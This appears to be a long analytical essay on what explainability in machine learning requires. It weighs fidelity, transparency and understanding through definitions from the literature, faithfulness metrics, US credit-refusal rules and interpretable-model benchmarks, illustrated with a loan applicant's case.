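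*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) repeats the requirement, but this isn't independent support, because Besold is also one of Doran's co-authors. The paper has a good example of what is missing when a system gives no reasoning. A bank that tells a rejected applicant "the algorithm said no" has given a reason, but it explains about as much as a parent's "because I said so".

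Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, also include reasoning in their definition, but seem to leave much of it to the person. They define explainability as a process that produces understanding in a chosen group of people by applying reasoning to transparent insights into a system, interpreted with background knowledge in a particular context. The insights have to be transparent, but the model itself may remain a black box. Ines could therefore reason from the true letter that clearing $4,000 of debt before she reapplies is worth the effort, without knowing how the forest works. Sokol and Flach use decision trees of different sizes to illustrate how transparency can fall short of explainability, since a reader may be able to see every part of a huge tree and still not understand it.

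Both definitions mention reasoning, but a system could meet one and fail the other. The definition that requires the machine to reason is much harder to satisfy than the one that requires somebody to be able to reason.

### Building correctness into the definition

Leue and colleagues compared four definitions of an explanation from software engineering, including those of Köhl and of Chazette, and merged them. Their first merged definition describes an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to understanding by a representative of the target group, in a context and with a goal. They deliberately chose "contributes", which is weaker than Köhl's requirement that an explanation make people understand. They see explaining as an exchange that may take several rounds, so no single message has to produce full understanding.

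They then drew up nine requirements for explainable systems. One is correctness, which means the explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. Another is goodness, which combines correctness with a measurable contribution to understanding. The merged definition included neither, so they looked at two invented scenes at a city junction to see whether people would need correctness and goodness.

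In one scene, a traffic system tells Alice, a passenger in an autonomous car, that roadworks have slowed her usual route and that the car will take another. In the other, Bob, an ambulance driver, can't see the junction ahead and asks how to get through it quickly and safely. The system sends him a route, with live pictures to check it against. Leue and colleagues conclude that Bob needs an explanation that is correct as well as understandable. They therefore revise the definition of an explanation to require "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding.

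Bob's predicament is a good reason to want correct explanations, but it doesn't show that incorrect explanations aren't explanations. Leue and colleagues concede in their conclusion that goodness is not necessary for explanations. They add it because explanations based on false information are undesirable and because they hope to support formal standards that auditors could use to certify systems. That is a reasonable way to write a standard, but the new wording is then a proposal about what people should accept, so it is weak evidence about what the word already means.

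The wording may also be too strict even for a standard. The bank can prove its true letter by rerunning the forest once. But it might be unable to prove a general statement such as "the forest usually treats debt as more important than savings", which could still be true and useful.

A more serious problem is that the new definition excludes explanations that describe the model correctly but rely on false information about the world. Suppose the bank's records list Ines's debt as $12,000 when she owes $2,000. A letter that attributes her refusal to a $12,000 debt has perfect fidelity, because the forest used that figure. But its picture of Ines is false, and the new definition also requires a correct picture of the surroundings. The letter would therefore not count as an explanation, even though it is what she needs to discover the mistake. It would count if the definition required only fidelity.

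### Whether an explanation needs an audience

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that an explanation, unlike in the definitions so far, doesn't need anyone to understand it. In their view, something is an explanation if it accurately maps onto the world in one of the ways that philosophers of science have described. They discuss four, of which the deductive kind, where the event follows from the premises, is the easiest to apply. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet near it. Adding the distance, the friction and the laws of motion would make this account harder to understand, but the movement would still follow from the premises. They conclude that extra complexity does not make anything less explainable.

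They apply this to a neural network that classifies breast density in mammograms. Researchers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a hospital its four-way classifications matched those of experts 90% of the time. To explain one classification, Erasmus and colleagues would deduce it from the weights on all the connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. No radiologist could take in all of this, but they regard that as a failure of understanding, not of explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one.

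On this account, the printout does explain why the bank refused Ines. Anyone with enough patience could trace her application through all 500 trees, average the results and arrive at 52. The false letter doesn't explain the refusal, because it doesn't fit the facts. Erasmus and colleagues therefore require something like fidelity but not understanding, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, read literally, require understanding but not fidelity.

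The opposing camp holds what philosophers call a pragmatic theory of explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which require the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, which require a good answer to give a particular audience. It argues for the pragmatic view on the grounds that people want explainable AI because they expect to understand it.

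Erasmus and colleagues were partly answering Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020). Both sides think that an explanation, in the traditional scientific sense, has to be true. Páez denies that black boxes have such explanations, since nobody can trace a particular success or failure through a network's hidden layers, and developers introduce randomness when they train it. These reasons are weaker than they look. Random training makes it hard to say why the bank ended up with this forest and not a slightly different one, but the finished forest will give Ines the same score every time. If Páez means only that nobody can take in the whole calculation, Erasmus and colleagues already agree.

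Páez's positive proposal is more persuasive. He wants researchers to aim at understanding, which doesn't require the whole truth. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, which helps passengers understand the network. The map still has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez calls such a model "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and how accurate it must be depends on its purpose.

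Other philosophers object that this can't be right for the question of *why* something happened. Someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed. It would be strange to say that this engineer can't understand the collapse. Both examples seem right. Newton's errors make no practical difference to a bridge, whereas the error about the vandals concerns the cause of the fire, which is what the owner wanted to know.

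The false letter resembles the story about the vandals because it is wrong about the one thing Ines wants to know. It therefore fails even if explanations don't have to be strictly true. Páez relaxes the demand for fidelity, but he still says that a model used to explain another should be as faithful as possible, with its limitations fully disclosed.

Besold and Uckelman reach a similar position. They say that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and at least approximates the truth, though they leave open how closely. They accept that, on this view, nobody can decide for someone else whether something is an explanation for that person. An auditor couldn't work with such a rule. Bohlender and Köhl's representative reader is a sensible fix, because an auditor can test a letter on typical applicants without knowing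 what goes on in each one's mind.

Part of this dispute is about words. Erasmus and colleagues agree that many calls for "explainability" are really calls for understandable explanations, and pragmatists can accept that the printout contains everything needed to derive Ines's score. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) use "explicability" for what the printout offers, which is that people can inspect a model's properties. They reserve "explainability" for making a system accessible in a way that people can understand.

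The separate term is worth having because the printout has uses. For example, an auditor could run it through a computer to check that the bank had applied its own model. But the pragmatists have the better case about explainability as a property that people demand of systems. If an accurate derivation were enough, any network with stored weights would already be explainable, and the bank could meet the demand by sending Ines a printout that fills several boxes.

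### What the standards bodies say

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates these issues neatly. Its report NISTIR 8312 (2021) sets out four principles for explainable AI systems:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
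- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Supplying an explanation is therefore a separate requirement from making it understandable or accurate. The false letter meets the first two principles but not the accuracy principle. The printout is accurate but not meaningful to Ines. Under these principles, people can call the false letter an explanation and still say that a system which produces only such letters is not explainable.

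The knowledge limits principle differs from the others. If the bank trained its forest on applicants who earn between $20,000 and $100,000, this principle would have the system decline to score someone who earns $2 million. That is good practice and a reason to rely on the system, but it has little to do with whether Ines can understand why the bank refused her. This principle is the closest that any definition here comes to making trustworthiness a condition.

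ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors that influence a system's results in a way that humans can understand. This definition implies some fidelity, because the factors must actually influence the results, but it allows a partial explanation that covers only the important ones. A note to the definition adds that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course of action. A system can therefore be explainable even when its decisions are poor. The later specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers different audiences more fully, for example in its advice on loan applicants.

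In the comparison below, "no" means that the definition doesn't require the property, even if its writers would welcome it. None of these definitions requires both a visible model and a trustworthy system, so none supports the all-properties reading of the necessity claim. The one-of-each reading has much more support. The definitions from Markus and colleagues, Leue and colleagues, and NIST all require both fidelity and understanding, and several others can be read as requiring both if false information can't produce understanding.

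| Definition | Fidelity | Transparency of the model | Understanding | Reasoning | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Implied, if understanding must be genuine | No | Yes, by a typical member of the group | No | No |
| Chazette and colleagues | Only if understanding requires it | No | Yes, by the addressee | No | No |
| Markus and colleagues | Yes | No, but a readable model is one route | Yes | No | No |
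| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, own definition | Not stated | No | Yes, by the audience | No | No |
| Doran and colleagues, "truly explainable" | Not stated | No | Yes | Yes, by the system | No |
| Sokol and Flach | Not stated | No, only of the insights | Yes, by a chosen group | Yes, applied to the insights | No |
| Leue and colleagues, revised wording | Yes, provably | No | Yes, measurably | No | No |
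| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes | No, though their examples draw on the workings | No | No | No |
| NIST | Yes | No | Yes, by the intended audience | No | Only in part, through knowledge limits |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Implied | No | Yes, by humans in general | No | No |

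## Fidelity: does the explanation match the model?

Apart from understanding itself, fidelity has the strongest case for being necessary for explainability. The false letter to Ines says that an income of $41,000 would have been enough. That might be true of another model, but it isn't true of the bank's forest, so if Ines believes it, she ends up understanding a model the bank doesn't use. An explanation can leave out the forest's inner workings, or describe unfair decisions, and still be about the forest, but not if it gets the forest's behaviour wrong.

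In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that researchers often take for granted that explainability requires fidelity, which the paper calls "faithfulness".

The necessity claim is about systems, though, and this argument only covers explanations. The forest doesn't become unexplainable when the bank sends a false letter, because the bank could have sent a true one. A system fails on fidelity only if nobody can produce an accurate enough account of it. Whether that ever happens depends on how people measure accuracy and how much they demand.

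### Counting agreements

When the explanation is a surrogate model, the usual measure of fidelity is an agreement score. With f for the original model and g for the surrogate, the formula is:

fidelity = (number of test cases x for which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test cases)

Say the bank fits a small decision tree to the forest and compares the two on 1,000 applicants.

| | Tree refuses | Tree accepts | Total |
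|---|---|---|---|
| Forest refuses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Forest accepts | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tree agrees with the forest on 920 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 92%. That is only slightly better than a rule that accepts everybody, which would agree with the forest on 900 applicants and explain nothing. The tree does much worse on the people most likely to want an explanation, agreeing on only 60 of the 100 whom the forest refuses. It accepts the other 40, so the bank can't use it to find out why the forest refused them.

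The score also depends on which cases are tested. If the bank tested equal numbers of refused and accepted applicants, the same tree would score about 78%, the average of 60% on refused applicants and 96% on accepted ones.

### Same outputs, different reasons

Even a surrogate that agrees with the forest on every past application can give the wrong reason for a refusal. Suppose the forest, in effect, refuses everyone who owes more than $10,000 and nobody else, and that the past applicants who owed that much were exactly the ones with less than $4,000 in savings. A surrogate that uses only savings would then match all the forest's past decisions. It would also refuse Ines, but it would imply that she needs another $1,000 in savings. If she saved the money and applied again with the same debt, the forest would still refuse her.

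Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS that used race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simpler model can use race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, does not depend on race beyond these correlations. If so, a statement like "the model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" could fit the predictions well but be false about how COMPAS makes them.

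Agreement scores reveal a model's reasoning only under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The savings surrogate violates this assumption, at least for past applicants. How much that matters depends on what people want to know. If a surrogate matched the forest on every possible application, Ines could use it to correctly answer all her questions about what she could change, even if its calculation were completely different. But it wouldn't help a developer find a fault in one of the 500 trees.

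Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility rather than its fidelity, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They worry that a judge could read a plausible but inaccurate explanation of a prediction that somebody will reoffend, and mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. They are equally suspicious of models that are supposedly readable by design. For example, researchers had treated attention, the weights that some language models place on different words, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on its fidelity.

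### Tests that change the input

Another way to test an explanation is to change the input and see what happens to the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three such tests. In the formulas, x is the original input and s(x) is how strongly the model supports the output in question, such as refusing Ines's application.

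*Sufficiency* applies to an explanation that names certain inputs as important. It measures whether those inputs are enough on their own to support the output, and a low value is good:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs kept)

*Comprehensiveness* measures whether the output depends on the named inputs, and a high value is good:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the named inputs deleted)

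*Infidelity* applies to feature attributions. The attribution φ assigns a number to each input, and I is a randomly chosen change that the tester subtracts from the inputs. A low value is good:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ · I is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, calculated by multiplying each input's attribution by its change and adding the results. The square brackets contain the actual fall.

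These tests can give opposite results on very simple models. Suppose two models each take two inputs, both inputs are set to 1, and deleting an input changes it to 0. The "both needed" model returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. The "either suffices" model returns 1 if at least one is. For each model, the explanation names input 1.

| Model | s(1,1) | Only input 1 kept: s(1,0) | Input 1 deleted: s(0,1) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
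|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 (worst) | 1 − 0 = 1 (best) |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 (best) | 1 − 1 = 0 (worst) |

In Ines's case, suppose input 1 stands for high debt, input 2 for low savings, and an output of 1 for a refusal. If the bank uses the "both needed" model, the explanation "high debt" is useful to her because paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan. But she would be wrong to conclude that the bank refuses everyone with high debt. If the bank uses the "either suffices" model, high debt is enough for a refusal, but paying it off wouldn't help her because her savings would still be too low.

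The explanation also gets the same infidelity score, ½, for both models if it is written as the attribution (1, 0) and the test deletes one input at a time, choosing each half the time. For the "both needed" model, it correctly predicts the effect of deleting input 1 but wrongly predicts that deleting input 2 will do nothing. For the "either suffices" model, it is wrong about input 1 and right about input 2. The attribution (0, 0) would get a perfect score for the second model, although it implies that neither input mattered.

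Shapley values don't distinguish the models either. With (0,0) as the comparison point, they assign ½ to each input in both models. Ines could therefore get the same attributions from two banks, even though paying off her debt would get her a loan at only one.

### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues describe a fidelity test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. The infidelity test, for instance, changes the input at random, counts a response in the explanation's favour if it is close to the explanation's prediction, and averages the results. The researchers rewrote eight published tests in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original test does.

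They also built one model with four inputs and compared three explanations of the same output. The first explanation ranks best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness, so an auditor's choice of test partly determines which explanation ranks best.

Disagreement of this kind could arise because people have rival conceptions of fidelity, as they do of fairness, or because the tests measure the same quantity imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the requirement of fidelity is incompletely specified. Accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, and an explanation such as "high debt" is ambiguous. It could mean that the refusal depended on high debt, or that high debt was enough for a refusal. Whether the explanation is faithful has a definite answer once somebody decides which claim it makes, over which alternatives, and how strictly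 the claim must hold.

The two toy models support this diagnosis. They are fully known, so measurement error can't explain why the tests disagree. But the framework partly builds in the conclusion that all eight tests share one standard of accuracy, because it admits only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on chosen inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it. Someone who holds that view could reject all eight tests.

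They also limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of important inputs. The true letter to Ines is much more specific, because it makes a claim that the bank can check by running the forest once.

### Credit refusals in the United States

US law required lenders to explain some decisions accurately long before they used neural networks to assess loans. A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges lenders that refuse credit to state their principal reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant might not see why it is relevant.

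The rules don't require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful. They also don't fix the number of reasons, although the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), this form of explanation is less precise than a counterfactual because it comes from law rather than computer science.

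The notice requirement has survived recent changes to the rules around it. In 2022 CFPB issued a circular on how the requirement applies to decisions by complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026 CFPB published a final rule that removed protection against lending practices with unintended discriminatory effects. The rule's effective date was 21 July, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule did not change the notice requirement. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the three changes they are challenging, none of which concerns the notices.

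From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help Ines if the bank had recorded her debt wrongly, but a list of data wouldn't tell her which item led to the refusal.

Lenders can choose among methods for selecting reasons, and the choice matters even for a model that anyone can read. In the commentary's two examples for scoring systems, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or people who only just passed. On the bank's scorecard, Ines loses 10 points on debt, 6 on income and 4 on savings compared with the average applicant, so the main reason is debt. Suppose that people who only just pass earn $50,000 on average,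 have saved $2,000 and owe $12,000, which gives exactly 60 points. Compared with them, Ines loses 10 points on income, loses nothing on debt and gains 2 on savings, so the only reason is income. Both notices accurately describe the scorecard, but they compare Ines with different groups.

Shanklin and colleagues find similar choices in a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The procedure groups related inputs into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. The paper's example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues would prefer a profile close to the pass mark, because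 a notice should tell people where they fell short of qualifying, and one of the two official methods works this way.

They find it harder to say how a notice should treat factors that act together. In their invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the heavy use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

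This is the "both needed" model again. Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone doesn't solve the problem, because in the "either suffices" case changing one factor has no effect and neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement, but they point out that lawmakers had more than one aim for the notices. One was to discourage discrimination, which requires lenders to reveal the real grounds for a decision instead of a harmless substitute. Another was to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors, which favours factors that would make a large difference if they changed. US law therefore requires fidelity but doesn't specify how to measure it or set a minimum score.

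### Can an imperfect explanation be good enough?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box "must be wrong" for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation disagrees with the model 10% of the time, people who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust the explanation or the model. Rudin proposes that researchers call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

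This argument assumes that an explanation is meant to reproduce the whole model. The true letter is a counterexample, because it contains one exactly correct claim about one applicant, and nobody could use it as a substitute for the forest. Anyone who accepts the argument and also requires perfect fidelity must conclude that no black box is explainable by post-hoc means.

The point about the wrong 10% is also weaker when the bank has both models. It can run the forest and the tree on all 1,000 applicants, find the 80 on whom they differ, and not use the tree to explain those decisions. The bank can't so easily detect a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin considers this problem more important, and it is a good reason not to rely on agreement scores alone.

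Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, but they conclude that researchers should treat fidelity as a matter of degree and work out when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. They describe an explanation as an approximation that loses information, so a critic who looks hard enough will always find an input for which it is wrong. They regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and think it unproductive to keep proving that methods lack it. A method might be faithful enough for judging whether film reviews are positive but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. The bank could apply this by using its tree only for groups of applicants on whom it has proved reliable.

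One of their own examples shows that usefulness can't be the whole standard. They imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People perform better with this system because they find the meaningful words more convincing, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. This is a weak counterexample to the claim that fidelity is necessary, because the highlights help people guess when the system is wrong but don't help them understand why it produced an answer.

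Fleisher (2022) draws on the philosophy of science to offer a better challenge to strict fidelity in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Critics object that methods like LIME only rationalise a model's decisions, because the surrogate uses a very different algorithm and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher compares surrogates to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of gas molecules and the forces between them, but it explains well enough why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside. Fleisher concludes that understanding a model requires neither perfect fidelity nor an explanation that computes in a similar way.

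The comparison is a persuasive reply to the demand for perfection, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is a good idealisation. In a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher says surrogates serve as idealisations "when things go well". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has not traditionally demanded strict truth, and looks for what separates acceptable idealisations from deceptive ones.

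One of Sullivan's examples in *SIDEs* shows how an idealisation can go wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The modellers later removed this simplification because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. It might not have mattered to someone who only wanted to know how far nitrogen from farms travels, but it distorted the comparison between farms and roads.

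The same test applies to the bank. For applications close to Ines's, a surrogate might approximate the forest's jagged response to debt with a straight line. The real response isn't straight, but she may still learn correctly from the surrogate that less debt would help and roughly how much she needs to pay off. The savings surrogate is wrong about which input she needs to change, so calling it an idealisation wouldn't make it a better explanation for her.

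### How much fidelity is enough

It is hard to find a fidelity threshold that doesn't depend on the explanation's purpose. Requiring perfect fidelity would exclude most surrogates, including useful ones. A more modest requirement is that an explanation should match the model more often than a rule that ignores the inputs, but whether it does can depend on which cases are counted. Across all 1,000 applicants, the bank's tree agrees with the forest 92% of the time, narrowly beating the 90% achieved by a rule that accepts everybody. On the 100 applicants the forest refused, the tree agrees only 60% of the time, while a rule that refuses everybody agrees 100% of the time. Beating such a rule is also not enough, because it shows only that the tree carries some information about the forest.

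Any higher threshold, such as 95%, would still leave open which errors matter. A manager who wants to know how many applicants the forest will refuse could use the tree as it is. The tree and the forest each refuse 100 people, because the 40 errors in one direction cancel the 40 in the other. But the tree is useless to the 40 people whom only the forest refuses, because it approves them. A regulator would need to know who the misclassified applicants are, because even a tree that agreed with the forest on 99% of applicants could hide discrimination if its ten errors all concerned the same small group.

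The purpose of an explanation therefore has to determine what the explanation must get right and how often. A bank has some room to choose a convenient purpose, but it could not defend the false letter this way, because the letter's only claim about the forest is untrue.

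## Transparency: must the workings be visible?

Fidelity is a relation between an explanation and a model, whereas transparency belongs to the model itself. The bank's scorecard is transparent and its forest isn't, but many models are harder to classify, because a person may be able to follow them in one way and not in another. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
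- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the procedure that trains the model, for instance well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

### Two linear models

Suppose the bank sets the scorecard's three weights by least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model to past data. A second team at the bank fits another linear model to the same customers, but with 3,000 engineered inputs, which the team has computed from the raw records to improve accuracy. One of them is the logarithm of an applicant's debt divided by their average bank balance over 14 months. Both models have the same form, with n = 3 for the first and n = 3,000 for the second:

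score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If Ines needs ten seconds to multiply and add each input, she can check her score on the first model in half a minute. The second model would take her more than eight hours, so it isn't simulatable.

The second model isn't decomposable either. The scorecard has one weight for debt, but in the second model debt might enter 400 of the engineered inputs, so no single weight would show its effect. Even weights on familiar inputs must be interpreted carefully. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

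Both models are algorithmically transparent. Least squares gives each model a single best set of weights, provided that no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

We therefore cannot tell whether a model is transparent just from knowing whether it is linear or a neural network. Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, add that a person could simulate a neural network with no hidden layers, which is little more than a weighted sum. A person may also be able to simulate a single prediction but not the whole model. For example, a full decision tree with 20 levels of questions has 1,048,576 possible end points, but each applicant answers only 20 questions.

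The third level has also changed meaning. Lipton applies it to training, but Belle and Papantonis apply it to the procedure that produces an output. Their example is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the same label as the most similar past case. The bank's forest ought to meet that standard, since the bank knows that the forest averages 500 trees, but Belle and Papantonis class tree ensembles as opaque. Anyone who says that explainability requires transparency needs to specify the level, which the 2023 survey doesn't do.

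### Opaque models and opaque people

The bank's true letter shows that an explainable system need not be transparent. Ines can use the letter without seeing any of the forest's trees, and it makes the forest comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense. Lipton describes another kind of post-hoc explanation, in which a diagnostic system supports its conclusion by pointing to similar cases, as doctors do when they cite case studies. A doctor using the system learns something useful even though its workings remain hidden.

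Human experts are an even clearer case, because if explainability required transparency, no human decision would be explainable. Suppose an experienced loan officer refuses Ines and tells her that she owes too much for her income. Most people would say the officer has explained the decision, even though nobody can simulate the officer's brain, break it into meaningful parts or prove anything about how it learned. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that the process by which people make decisions may differ from the process by which they explain them.

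A defender of the claim could reply that human explanations set a poor standard. Lipton mentions evidence that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. This is a serious problem, but it concerns fidelity, because the stated reasons were not the real ones, and people discovered it without looking inside anyone's brain. An auditor could test the loan officer the same way as the forest, by presenting applications that differ in only one respect and comparing the decisions.

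Another reply is that people tolerate opaque colleagues because there is no other kind, whereas a bank can choose a readable model. This is a good argument for choosing one, and close to the best case anyone has made for transparency, but it doesn't show that the forest is unexplainable.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several co-authors adopt the principle that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible", instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin worries that such explanations are imperfect approximations, and a readable model doesn't need one.

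Visible workings can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less treatment. Someone testing a black box could find this fault by switching asthma on and off, but only if they thought to test asthma, while someone reading through all the weights could find it without suspecting asthma first.

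Rudin and co-authors deny that readable models are generally less accurate than black boxes, which is the usual argument for using black boxes. They report that most methods perform similarly on tabular data, such as the bank's records, which has a row for each case and a column for each input. In Rudin's earlier paper, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS.

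Later comparisons partly support this. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, with seven common machine-learning models. After 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which leaves open the possibility that an interpretable model is sometimes less accurate.

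In January 2026, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues published *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a much larger benchmark of readable models on 216 real datasets. They tested nine methods on the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number and seven on the 79 that involved a yes-or-no classification, with four methods used for both. For each method, they split every dataset in four different ways, each time using half the data for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final test. This produced over 14,000 evaluations from more than 700,000 training runs.

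On the numerical tasks, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) ranked first. It is a modern form of GA2M, one of the eleven methods in the 2023 survey. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two. Plain linear models did worst. On the classification tasks, EBM had a slight lead and a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking. A bank predicting who will repay a loan would therefore have to try several models.

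One method makes trees more readable by searching for the smallest one that still predicts well. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, but took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues didn't test whether people understood any of the models. They compared readability only within each family of models, by counting the non-zero weights in linear models and the nodes in trees.

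This benchmark can't settle the dispute about accuracy, because it includes no black boxes. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new methods, does include them. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new tabular model, reproduces TabArena's October 2026 results for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The table below shows five of those methods. The Elo rating, as in chess, reflects how often a method beats the others, and the last column shows the average gap between the method and the best one on each dataset.

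| Method | Type | Elo | Share of comparisons won | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 95% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Large set of boosted trees | 1,411 | 62% | 17.1% |
| EBM | Readable additive model | 1,254 | 45% | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Average of many trees | 1,173 | 36% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 19% | 33.8% |

EBM does better than the random forest, so the bank might gain both accuracy and readability by replacing its forest. That supports Rudin. But the newest black boxes are now well ahead of EBM, and a bank that insisted on a plain linear model would usually lose even more accuracy. The claim that readability requires no loss of accuracy on tabular data was easier to defend in 2021. The loss also depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive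 models perform worse where the outcome depends mainly on many inputs acting together. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) also reports that in Ines's field, better performance often means less interpretability.

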